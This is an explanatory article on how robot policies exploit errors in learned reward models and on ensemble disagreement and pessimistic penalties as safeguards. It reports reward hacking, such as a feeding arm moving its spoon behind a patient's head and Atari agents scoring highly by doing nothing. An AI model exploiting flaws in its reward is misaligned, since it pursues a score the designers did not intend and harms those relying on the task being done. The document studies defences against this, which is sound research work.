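# Ensemble disagreement and pessimism as safeguards against exploiting learned robot rewards

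## Learned rewards for robots and how policies exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries something, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many robot tasks nobody can write the scoring program by hand, so engineers fit a model to human judgements and use its output as the score. This model has errors, and a robot trained hard enough on it can end up exploiting those errors to score highly instead of doing the task. One type of safeguard is to train several scoring models and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the score may be wrong. How well this works depends on where the scores come from and why training leads robots to exploit their errors.

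### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

When a robot arm wipes a plate clean, the *state* is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at a given moment, including the angles of the joints, the position of the plate and the food still on it. The robot usually has only partial evidence of the state, such as camera images and joint readings. It takes an *action*, such as moving the sponge two centimetres to the left, which leads to a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network. Many policies are partly random. They give each action a probability, which lets the robot discover actions that work better than the ones it usually takes.

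After each action comes a *reward*, a single number that grades the immediate result. Training does not aim at the next reward alone, because a good move may pay off only later (the arm has to fetch the sponge before it can wipe anything). It aims at the *return*, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

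G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, while at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the policy and in the world. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

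In this set-up, only the reward carries information about what the designers want. If the reward goes up whenever the sponge moves across the plate, training produces an arm that moves the sponge across the plate, whether or not the plate gets clean.

### Why robot rewards are learned

Hand-written rewards work where a computer can measure everything that matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a simulated walking task whose reward adds up terms for tracking, motion, effort, collisions and contact, all of which are available in a simulator. The survey also notes that a program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions but needs some other kind of evidence to judge cleanliness. On a real robot, even the positions may be missing, and a camera image is often the only record of whether the task was completed.

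Hand-written rewards are also brittle, because whoever writes the reward has to foresee what the policy might do, and the policy is free to do badly at anything the formula leaves out. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that rewards for real robots usually come either from people who label every attempt by hand or from complex functions that people tune through long trial and error. The tuning also has to start again with each task. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward design as a major bottleneck in robot manipulation, because a reward that arrives only on success gives training little to go on, and a hand-written one that gives guidance along the way takes a lot of engineering for each task.

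Engineers increasingly learn the reward from data. A *learned reward* is a model, fitted to human judgements or other data, that scores a robot's behaviour and serves as its training reward. The *true reward* is what the designers want. Nobody has a formula for it on a real robot, but researchers often have one in simulation, where they use it only to produce the labels for fitting the learned reward and to grade the finished policy.

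### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it hard to score a robot's behaviour consistently, but much easier to compare two recordings and pick the better behaviour. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* learns a reward from these choices and then trains a policy on that reward.

The link between picks and numbers is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the total reward that the model gives to recording A, summed over its steps. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

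P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability is 0.5 when the two totals are equal, 0.73 when A is ahead by 1, and 0.88 when A is ahead by 2. The formula therefore allows for people who are inconsistent about close calls but fairly reliable about clear ones.

To fit the reward, engineers adjust the network until the picks that people actually made become as probable as possible. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write this as a product of the probabilities of all the picks. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and that sum is the loss that training minimises:

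Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(R(rejected) − R(preferred)))

Suppose the model scores A 2 points higher than B. If the person picked A, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the person picked B, it adds 2.13. The strength of a pair's effect on the network is one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's pick, so pairs the model already predicts well barely change the network, while pairs it predicts badly change it a lot.

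This loss depends only on differences between the recordings' total scores, so adding the same constant to every total changes nothing. Two models can therefore rank all behaviour identically even when their raw scores are offset from each other. More importantly, the loss covers only recordings that somebody compared. It does not constrain the score for behaviour unlike any of them, so the network's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

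Robot rewards can also be learned without comparisons. A *success classifier* is a network trained on completed and uncompleted attempts to recognise when the task is done. *VE2VF* (2026) uses one on a real robot to give a reward only on completion. A *progress score* also grades partial completion. Lee and colleagues score a whole attempt from 1 to 5, while *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on expert videos, with a target that rises evenly to 1 by the last frame.

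### Online and offline training

How much an error in the learned reward matters depends partly on whether anyone can correct it. In *online* training, the robot, real or simulated, keeps acting while it learns, so people can label recordings of its newest behaviour and engineers can refit the reward with those labels. If the arm learns to wave the sponge above the plate because that scores well, someone can watch the video and mark waving as worse than wiping, and refitting the reward then lowers the score for waving. On a real robot, this takes robot time, causes wear, and requires someone to reset the scene after each attempt. Online training makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. Many systems fit the reward once, freeze it, and train the policy against it until the budget runs out.

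*Offline* training uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new trials. This suits robots because recordings are easy to reuse and a bad policy can't break anything during training. But the trained policy may behave in ways that the recordings do not contain, and nobody can see or label that behaviour during training. Adding more data of the wrong kind does not help. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has to insert a cup. If the recordings contain no successful insertion, more failed attempts may never reveal the contact adjustments that the task needs.

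### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls, or while a particular failure becomes more common. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies this law to learned rewards.

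The second half of the definition is newer. Researchers have mostly looked for a drop in a trusted measure as training continues. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this can miss exploitation, because the success rate can rise while one specific kind of failure also becomes more common. At first, the policy mostly fails in harmless ways that score poorly. Training turns some of those failures into successes and others into a failure that scores well.

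A policy can do badly because the algorithm failed to find high-scoring behaviour, or because it found such behaviour and the scores were wrong. The second case is over-optimisation. Tien and colleagues separate the two by using the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward. If the bad policy scores higher than this one, the search succeeded and the learned reward is wrong. This happened with an assistive feeding arm that learned to bring its spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

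The usual test of a reward model, checking how many held-out labelled comparisons it gets right, gives little protection against exploitation. The held-out recordings come from the same source as the training recordings, but policy training then moves the robot towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which can be very different from the behaviour in either set.

### Why maximising an estimate selects overestimates

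Errors in a learned reward do not cancel out across the behaviours that training selects, although they may well do so across all behaviours, with some scoring too high and others too low. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose a robot can choose among 100 behaviours, each with a true value of 0. The learned reward scores each one as 0 plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every score is right on average. The robot picks the behaviour with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws, and by symmetry the expected highest score is half of that, or about 2.5, even though the chosen behaviour's true value is 0.

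Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in two lines, comparing the top-scoring behaviour with the truly best one. The top-scoring behaviour's score is at least as high as the truly best behaviour's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best behaviour. Because that error averages zero, the overestimate cannot be negative on average, and in practice it is nearly always positive.

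The overestimate grows with the number of behaviours searched. Under the same assumptions, it is 0.85 with three behaviours, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.2 with a thousand. It shrinks when the behaviours differ in true value. With three behaviours whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the top score exceeds the best true value by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are worth the same. Early in training, a robot is probably close to the equal-value case, where the overestimate is larger, because almost everything it can do fails about equally.

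Real errors also tend to be small for behaviour that resembles the labelled recordings and large for behaviour that does not, so choosing the highest score tends to select behaviour whose score is unreliable. Suppose the errors have standard deviation 0.5 for 90 of the 100 behaviours and 2 for the other ten, which resemble nothing that was labelled. The top score then comes from one of those ten about 19 times in 20, and it averages about 3.

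Training adjusts a policy network's parameters gradually over many thousands of attempts rather than literally choosing from a list, and a reward network makes similar errors on similar behaviours. In one respect this makes the problem worse than the calculation suggests, because a frozen reward model gives the same behaviour the same inflated score every time. Once found, an overestimate is therefore indistinguishable from a dependable source of reward, and further training makes the behaviour more frequent.

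The learned reward is therefore also poor evidence of how well a policy trained on it performs. Researchers in other fields routinely rely on similar evidence. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making in one management journal and found that all but two evaluated their policies with an estimated model in a way that makes policies look better than they are.

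A designer can instead fit five reward models and average their scores. If the five errors on each behaviour are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The expected maximum of normal draws scales with their standard deviation, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, so the top-scoring behaviour's expected score drops from 2.5 to about 1.1. Each additional model helps less, and lowering the expected score to 0.56 would take twenty.

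When all true values are equal, a smaller overestimate cannot lead to a better choice. It can if we add one more behaviour whose true value is 2. A single model ranks this behaviour first only about a third of the time, because one of the hundred worthless behaviours usually scores higher by chance. The average of five models ranks it first about 96% of the time.

These gains depend on the models' errors being independent, and they shrink as the errors become correlated. Each model gets its own random initialisation or its own sample of the labels, in the hope that the models will not all be wrong about the same behaviour. If one model greatly overrated a behaviour, the others would then give it ordinary scores, and the gap would expose the error before the policy had learned to exploit it.

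## Disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty

A *reward ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task that differ in their random start, data sample or design. *Disagreement* is the spread of their outputs on one input. Models fitted to the same labels have to give similar answers where labels are plentiful but can differ where there are none, so a wide spread suggests that the labels don't support the score. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using neural-network ensembles to estimate uncertainty, as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, still describes ensembles as the predominant approach.

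### Building an ensemble

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 comparisons of plate-wiping clips and trains five reward models separately on them. The models have the same architecture but start from different random weights. All five fit the comparisons about equally well, but they end up with different weights, so they extrapolate differently to behaviour that the comparisons don't cover.

For any new behaviour, the K models give K rewards, R₁ to R_K. The ensemble's reward is usually their mean, and its disagreement is usually their standard deviation:

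μ = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

σ = √( Σ (R_k − μ)² / (K − 1) )

If the five models score a gentle wipe at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. If they score a strange flick of the sponge at −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 and 3.0, the mean is again 1.0, but the standard deviation is 1.25. A policy trained on the mean would treat the two behaviours as equally good.

A standard deviation computed from so few models is a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, it is typically off by about a third with five models and about a sixth with twenty, compared with the value from a very large ensemble.

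The mean can give some models more weight than others. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on preferences from 100 simulated annotators who often contradicted one another. Each of their reward models first encodes its input as a probability distribution. The ensemble gives more weight to models whose encoding lies far from a fixed reference distribution, because an encoding close to the reference means the model has picked up little about that input.

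### What variety costs

Starting each reward model from different random weights is the way to get variety that takes the least design effort, because the engineer only has to run the same training code several times. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this was enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions for simulated control tasks. Training and running five networks still takes about five times the computation of one, which matters little for a small network that reads joint angles but a lot for a large one that reads video.

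Engineers can also give each model its own sample of the labels. In *bootstrapping*, each model gets 1,000 comparisons drawn at random from the 1,000 available, with repeats allowed, so its sample leaves out about 37% of them. This makes the models differ more, but each one learns from fewer distinct labels, which is a drawback when people have to produce the labels.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used comparisons of text summaries to test whether bootstrapping helps. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could measure the ensemble's error on every pair. Bootstrapping slightly improved the match between disagreement and error, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Ensemble size had a larger effect,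 though going from three models to 42 raised the rank correlation between disagreement and error only from 0.25 to 0.36.

Several small output networks, called *heads*, can share one large *backbone* that turns the input into a list of features. This saves computation because the backbone runs only once per input. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. It also tests eight *LoRA adapters*, small sets of trainable weights that modify a frozen backbone throughout its layers. Adapters require more computation than heads, but they let each model change the features it uses. Heads can only combine the existing features in different ways, so if the backbone has discarded the information about whether food is still on the plate, no head can recover it.

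Training several backbones from scratch is the most expensive option. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) did this with five text models that differed only in their random seed, then fitted five reward models to each. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different backbones disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 texts was best. Reward models that shared a backbone tended to overrate the texts that the others scored highest. This suggests that much of the variety among reward models comes from pretraining, the stage that engineers are least able to repeat.

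### Missing data and divided opinion

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more labels could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the labels or the world, which more data would not remove. A safeguard against exploitation needs to detect epistemic uncertainty, because a policy can exploit a reward that nobody has checked.

Suppose nobody has labelled a clip in which the arm scrubs with the edge of the sponge. Five reward models estimate the probability that a person would prefer this to ordinary wiping as 0.95, 0.80, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Now suppose that 100 people have compared a fast wipe that splashes with a slow one that doesn't, and split 50–50. For this comparison, the models give probabilities of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48.

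The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average alone cannot tell them apart. The spread can. For a yes-or-no label, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average probability, and *RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to split it:

total variance = variance of the models' probabilities + average of each model's own p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second aleatoric. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but it splits into 0.105 epistemic and 0.145 aleatoric for edge-scrubbing, and 0.0002 and 0.2498 for the fast and slow wipes. Labelling some edge-scrubbing clips would reduce the disagreement between the models, but asking another 100 people about the wipes would probably just confirm the tie.

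The distinction is harder to see with few labels. If only four people compared the wipes and split 2–2, bootstrapping might give one model three votes for the fast wipe and another model three for the slow one. The two models would then disagree because of noise in the labels, but this disagreement still counts as epistemic uncertainty because more labels would remove it.

Whether a spread in rewards is purely epistemic depends on what the models output. In the standard Bradley–Terry set-up, each behaviour has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in the person's choice, so *RewardUQ* treats the spread as epistemic. Other models output a probability distribution over rewards, which can also include aleatoric uncertainty. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for simulated robot manipulation, separates the two with the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, which is the uncertainty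 of the ensemble's combined distribution minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. It is large when each model has low uncertainty but their predictions differ.

Researchers can also measure the noise in the labels directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several human ratings for each state and action and uses their variability as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. It takes the epistemic part from the spread of an ensemble of value networks. Collecting several ratings avoids inferring the noise from a fitted model, but multiplies the number of labels needed.

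### The additive constant

The loss depends only on differences in total reward between clips. When the clips are equal in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change those differences, so each model ends up with its own arbitrary constant. These offsets distort the standard deviation across models.

The table gives the rewards per step that three models assign to three behaviours. For wiping and waving, Model B's rewards are 5 higher than Model A's, and Model C's are 5 lower.

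| Behaviour | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 0.3 | 5.3 | −4.7 | 0.3 | 5.00 |
| Waving | 0.1 | 5.1 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| Jabbing | 0.6 | 4.8 | −4.8 | 0.2 | 4.81 |

Over ten steps, all three models score wiping 2 points above waving, so each gives an 88% chance that a person prefers wiping. Despite this perfect agreement, the standard deviation of their scores for each behaviour is 5. The models do disagree about jabbing. Model A gives a 95% chance that a person prefers it to wiping, Model C 27%, and Model B less than 1%. But jabbing has the lowest standard deviation of the three behaviours, so a penalty based on raw disagreement would be smallest for the only behaviour that should be penalised.

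Taking the lowest or the median reward fails as well. Model C always gives the lowest reward here and Model A always gives the median, so either rule reduces the ensemble to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues call such statistics meaningless when the constants differ. In their text models, the constant can also differ between prompts. A robot reward model trained on several tasks has a similar problem if people only compare clips within the same task, because each task then has its own free constant.

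The simplest remedy is to centre each model's rewards by subtracting their average over a shared set of recordings. If that set consists of wiping and waving, the averages to subtract are 0.2, 5.2 and −4.8. The standard deviation then drops to 0 for wiping and waving, and to 0.4 for jabbing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) normalises each model's rewards before averaging them. Dividing each model's rewards by their spread also helps, because comparisons fix the scale of the rewards only loosely. If the labels never contradict one another, doubling every reward fits them better, so the final scale depends largely on when training stops.

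Eisenstein and colleagues instead remove the constant during training. They add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (R(preferred) + R(rejected))², which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* adopts this penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook the problem. For robots, the penalty has to stay small, because a strong one would push the rewards for two excellent clips and the rewards for two terrible clips towards the same average of zero.

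Another option is to measure disagreement in predicted preferences rather than raw rewards, because any constant added to a model's rewards cancels. Each model gives a probability that trajectory A is preferred to trajectory B, and the disagreement is the variance of those probabilities. Shin and colleagues use a simpler version based on votes. If a fraction p of the models rank A higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p).

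Counting votes ignores how confident each model is, so missing data and divided opinion can again look the same. For both edge-scrubbing and the fast and slow wipes, two of the five models give a probability above 0.5, so the vote measure is 0.24, the highest value possible with five models. Shin and colleagues also test *information gain*, the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. Information gain is 0.35 bits for edge-scrubbing and 0.0006 bits for the wipes.

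Disagreement measures based on preferences are suited to choosing which pair of behaviours to show a person. Lowering the reward of a single behaviour requires a measure of disagreement about that behaviour alone, so the models' rewards have to be centred first.

### Alternatives to ensembles

*Dropout* produces several predictions from one network. During training, the algorithm switches off a random subset of units at each step. Keeping dropout on at prediction time and running the same input through the network many times gives a spread of outputs. This method requires training only one model, but the size of the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate and does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate.

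Bayesian methods use a *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions given the labels. A reward function has a high posterior probability if it was plausible before the labels were seen and it predicts people's choices well. Computing the posterior over all the weights of a large network is usually too slow, so practical versions often compute it only for the weights of the last layer.

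The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features z that a frozen backbone extracts from each input, and the uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H accumulates the feature differences between the two items in each labelled pair. Uncertainty is therefore low when z points in a direction along which many labelled pairs differ, and high when it points in a direction along which none do.

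*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which samples reward functions from the posterior instead. It learns 64 features from recordings of Atari games and then freezes them. It repeatedly proposes a small change to the 64 weights and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new weights explain the preferences. A recording's total reward is the weights multiplied by its summed features, so those sums need computing only once. With 66 preferences, a laptop drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for every proposal, needed more than ten hours to draw a single reward function.

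Brown and colleagues tested whether they could use these samples to detect a policy that exploits the learned reward by doing nothing. In some games, doing nothing keeps the game running for a very long time, so a reward that is slightly positive at each step adds up to a large total. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy had a true score of zero but an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best-trained of four ordinary policies.

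They also computed a cautious estimate, the return that a policy exceeds under 95% of the sampled reward functions, and repeated the analysis with dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. Each cell below gives the cautious estimate for doing nothing, then for the best-trained ordinary policy. The method detects the exploit if the first number is lower.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Five-model ensemble | Dropout |
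|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557 / 32 | −5,644 / −304 | −3,386 / 11 |
| Breakout | 1.0 / 6.2 | −95,987 / −2,140 | 3,912 / 29 |
| Enduro | −32 / 193 | −3,876 / 270 | 850 / 422 |
| Seaquest | 843 / 25 | −28,210 / −837 | 10,479 / 214 |
| Space Invaders | 3.8 / 64 | −312 / 9 | −8.6 / 15.6 |

The ensemble caught the exploit in all five games, Bayesian REX in four, and dropout in two. In Seaquest, nearly all the sampled reward functions were wrong in the same direction, and adding one ranked recording of the agent doing nothing corrected them. These results cover one crude exploit in video games, so they are weak evidence of which method would catch subtler exploits on a robot.

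The ensemble did worse at ranking ordinary policies. In Beam Rider, its cautious estimate was −120 for the weakest policy and −304 for the strongest, so it ranked the strongest below the weakest. The additive constant in each model's per-step reward may be partly responsible. Brown and colleagues subtracted each model's average return for the weakest policy. This cancels the constant only if all games last equally long, but the better policies survived for longer.

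Bayesian REX also made a mistake in Breakout, giving its lowest cautious estimate, −370, to a policy whose true score of 401 was far better than that of any recording it had learned from. That policy broke bricks that no recorded player had reached. Unfamiliar behaviour raises uncertainty whether it is good or bad, and Bayesian REX needed two more ranked recordings before its estimates separated this policy from doing nothing.

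Distance to the recorded data measures unfamiliarity without a reward model. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, takes the average distance from each state and action to its ten nearest neighbours in the data and lowers the reward where that average is large. The distances can be computed once, before training. On a simulated one-legged hopper, this raised the average score from 80 to 99 and cut the variation between runs by about three-quarters, while two other simulated robots showed no clear change. These experiments used given rewards, so they do not test whether distance catches errors in a learned reward. Distance still flags unfamiliar behaviour when every reward model agrees. However, it treats all differences alike, so two camera images can be far apart because the lighting changed, or close together even though one shows a clean plate and the other a dirty one.

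### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. When it gives an 80% chance that people prefer the first of two clips, they should prefer that clip about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of similar predictions. If people prefer the first clip in 70 of 100 pairs with a prediction of 80%, that group's gap is 0.1.

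*RewardUQ* also tests the uncertainty estimates. It turns each estimate into a range of plausible rewards, μ ± βσ, and uses these ranges to calculate lower and upper limits for each preference probability. The *expected bound calibration error* measures how far observed frequencies fall outside those limits. Very wide ranges would pass this test without being useful, so *RewardUQ* adds a score that favours correct, confident predictions and penalises wrong ones. A prediction is confident when the ranges for the two items do not overlap.

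*RewardUQ* compares heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head, training them on three sets of text preferences and testing them on a fourth. The Bayesian head scores highest in most settings but falls behind the ensemble of heads on one training set. The size of the backbone and its earlier training matter more than the choice of method, and methods with a frozen backbone do much better if that backbone was already trained as a reward model. Calibration errors are mostly below 0.1 for the predictions and lower still for the limits. *RewardUQ* uses only text data and trains no policy on these rewards, so its results do not show which method best prevents exploitation.

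An ensemble can also be well calibrated, meaning that it accurately estimates how often it errs, without its members disagreeing most on the predictions it gets wrong. The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated, but disagreement within the ensembles explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

Policy training moves a policy's outputs away from the examples used in calibration tests and tests of held-out accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But as a summarising policy trained on one of them moved away from the labelled data, the models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs. Disagreement grew less among models that shared a backbone.

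## Pessimistic rewards and the argument for them

If ensemble disagreement identifies scores that the labels don't support, an engineer can lower those scores before the policy learns to exploit them. *Pessimism* means choosing behaviour using a deliberately low estimate of its reward or value where there is little evidence. Several formulas give such an estimate, and they can rank behaviours differently.

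### The formulas

The usual choice is to subtract an *uncertainty penalty*, an amount that grows with disagreement, from the ensemble's mean:

pessimistic reward = μ − λσ

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as the reward minus λ times a measure of uncertainty, usually ensemble disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, subtracts λ times the variance instead, which penalizes small disagreements less and large ones more.

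Another option is to take the lowest of the K rewards. This needs no coefficient. Coste and colleagues point out that it resists exploitation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the behaviour. The minimum also gets more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

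*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 40%. With five models, this is the average of the two lowest scores. For the worst 5%, it is the lowest score alone, so small fractions are only useful with many reward functions. The 95% cautious estimate in Bayesian REX is the related *value at risk*, which does not depend on how bad the returns are under the worst 5% of reward functions, while CVaR averages over them.

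The *soft minimum* is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E averages over the models. The exponential gives low scores more weight, and β controls how much more. When β is large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so its average is close to 1 − μ/β and the logarithm of that is close to −μ/β. Multiplying by −β gives the mean, μ. The next term in the expansion is −σ²/(2β), so for large β the soft minimum is almost the same as a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

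For small β, let m be the lowest score and take exp(−m/β) out of the average:

soft minimum = m − β log E[exp(−(r − m)/β)]

The remaining average is at most 1, and it is at least 1/K because the lowest-scoring model alone contributes that much. The soft minimum therefore lies between m and m + β log K, and it approaches m as β approaches 0. With five models, it exceeds m by at most 1.61β.

A penalty can reverse a choice. Suppose the five models that scored a gentle wipe at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 score a flick of the sponge at −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 and 4.0, so that one model greatly overrates the flick.

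| Reward | Gentle wipe | Flick |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mean − standard deviation (λ = 1) | 0.84 | −0.46 |
| Average of the worst 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Soft minimum, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

A policy trained on the mean learns to flick. All the pessimistic rewards except the soft minimum with β = 10 favour the wipe. Even a weak penalty is enough here, since the wipe scores higher for any λ above 0.13.

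### A guarantee when the dynamics are known

Suppose the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state, are known, as in a simulator, so that only the reward is uncertain. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most u(s,a) for any state s and action a. Write J_f(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π under reward f, and U(π) for the expected discounted sum of u under π. Let π* be the policy that maximises J_r, and π̂ the policy that maximises J_{r̂−u}. Then J_r(π̂) is at most 2U(π*) below J_r(π*).

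The proof has three steps:

1. J_r(π̂) ≥ J_{r̂−u}(π̂), because the true reward is at least r̂ − u in every state.
2. J_{r̂−u}(π̂) ≥ J_{r̂−u}(π*), because π̂ maximises this return.
3. J_{r̂−u}(π*) ≥ J_r(π*) − 2U(π*), because r̂ is at least r − u, so r̂ − u is at least r − 2u.

Chaining them gives J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − 2U(π*). If γ is 0.99 and u is 0.01 at every step of the best policy's path, U(π*) is 1 and the loss is at most 2. This is a strong guarantee when true rewards are at most 1 per step, since the highest possible return is then 100. If u is 0.5 at every step, the bound allows a loss of 100, as large as the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

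Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most U(π*) + U(π₀), where π₀ is the policy that maximises r̂ alone. The second term can be large, because π₀ may get its high score where u is large. The penalty replaces that term with a second U(π*), so errors on bad behaviour no longer loosen the bound. The labels therefore have to cover good behaviour well but can leave out most bad behaviour.

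*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a bound with the same factor of two when the dynamics are also unknown. It also shows that, when rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, no method can improve on pessimism by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The offline algorithm *MOPO* (2020) has a similar guarantee against any comparison policy, including the one that collected the data. The three steps above also work for any comparison policy, since the last two don't rely on π* being the best policy.

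### Four premises

A real ensemble provides no proven u, only disagreement. The argument that penalising disagreement prevents harmful exploitation, and still leaves a useful robot, therefore needs four premises:

1. Harmful exploitation works through overestimated reward.
2. The ensemble's members disagree where the overestimate is large.
3. The penalty is at least as large as the error.
4. Good behaviour lies where disagreement is low.

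The first premise fits the typical case of over-optimisation, in which training finds a behaviour whose score is too high. But a policy can also be bad because the learned reward scores good alternatives too low, and a penalty doesn't raise their scores. The second premise fails when all the models score the same behaviour too high. If they do so by the same amount, their disagreement is zero, and so is the penalty for any choice of λ.

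### Is the penalty as large as the error?

Even in favourable conditions, the penalty needs a large λ to cover the error. Suppose each model's error on each behaviour is an independent normal draw with mean zero. With five models and λ = 0.95, the penalty covers any overestimate in the mean score of a given behaviour 95% of the time. But training searches through many behaviours and tends to find the ones where the penalty is too small. Covering 100 behaviours at once with the same 95% confidence requires a λ of about 3.8.

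Most of that increase comes from estimating σ from only five scores, since five wrong models sometimes give similar scores by chance. With twenty models, the two figures are 0.39 and 0.87.

Taking the minimum has a similar weakness. If each of five models is independently as likely to overrate a behaviour as to underrate it, all five overrate 1 behaviour in 32. The damage is smaller, though, because the minimum then overestimates only by the smallest of the five errors.

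Disagreement was only weakly related to error in Gleave and Irving's ensembles, so a λ that covers the error on one behaviour may be far too small or too large for another. *MOPO* acknowledges that its practical estimate of model error has no theoretical guarantee. It leaves the user to choose λ, which should be larger if the estimate is too low. Researchers can tune λ against the true reward in simulation, but on a real robot somebody has to run the resulting policies and judge them.

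Theorists avoid this problem by considering far more reward functions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes every reward function in a chosen class that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then plans for the worst of them. If the class contains the true reward and the cut-off is generous enough, this set very likely includes the true reward, and planning for the worst case then guards against errors in the learned reward. An ensemble of five is a small sample from such a set, and its training does not search for the reward function that would score the policy's current behaviour lowest.

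### Does good behaviour lie where the models agree?

Suppose every labelled recording of the plate-wiping arm begins with the arm at rest. The models' scores for resting average about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their scores for a promising new way of wiping average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With λ = 1, the pessimistic reward is −0.05 for resting and −0.2 for wiping, so the arm learns to do nothing. If u equals the penalty, the guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of up to 1.6 per step.

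Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, identifies coverage as the limiting factor and notes that poor coverage can make guarantees vacuous even for simple tasks. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) observes that maximising a penalised lower bound does not guarantee a policy that does better than chance.

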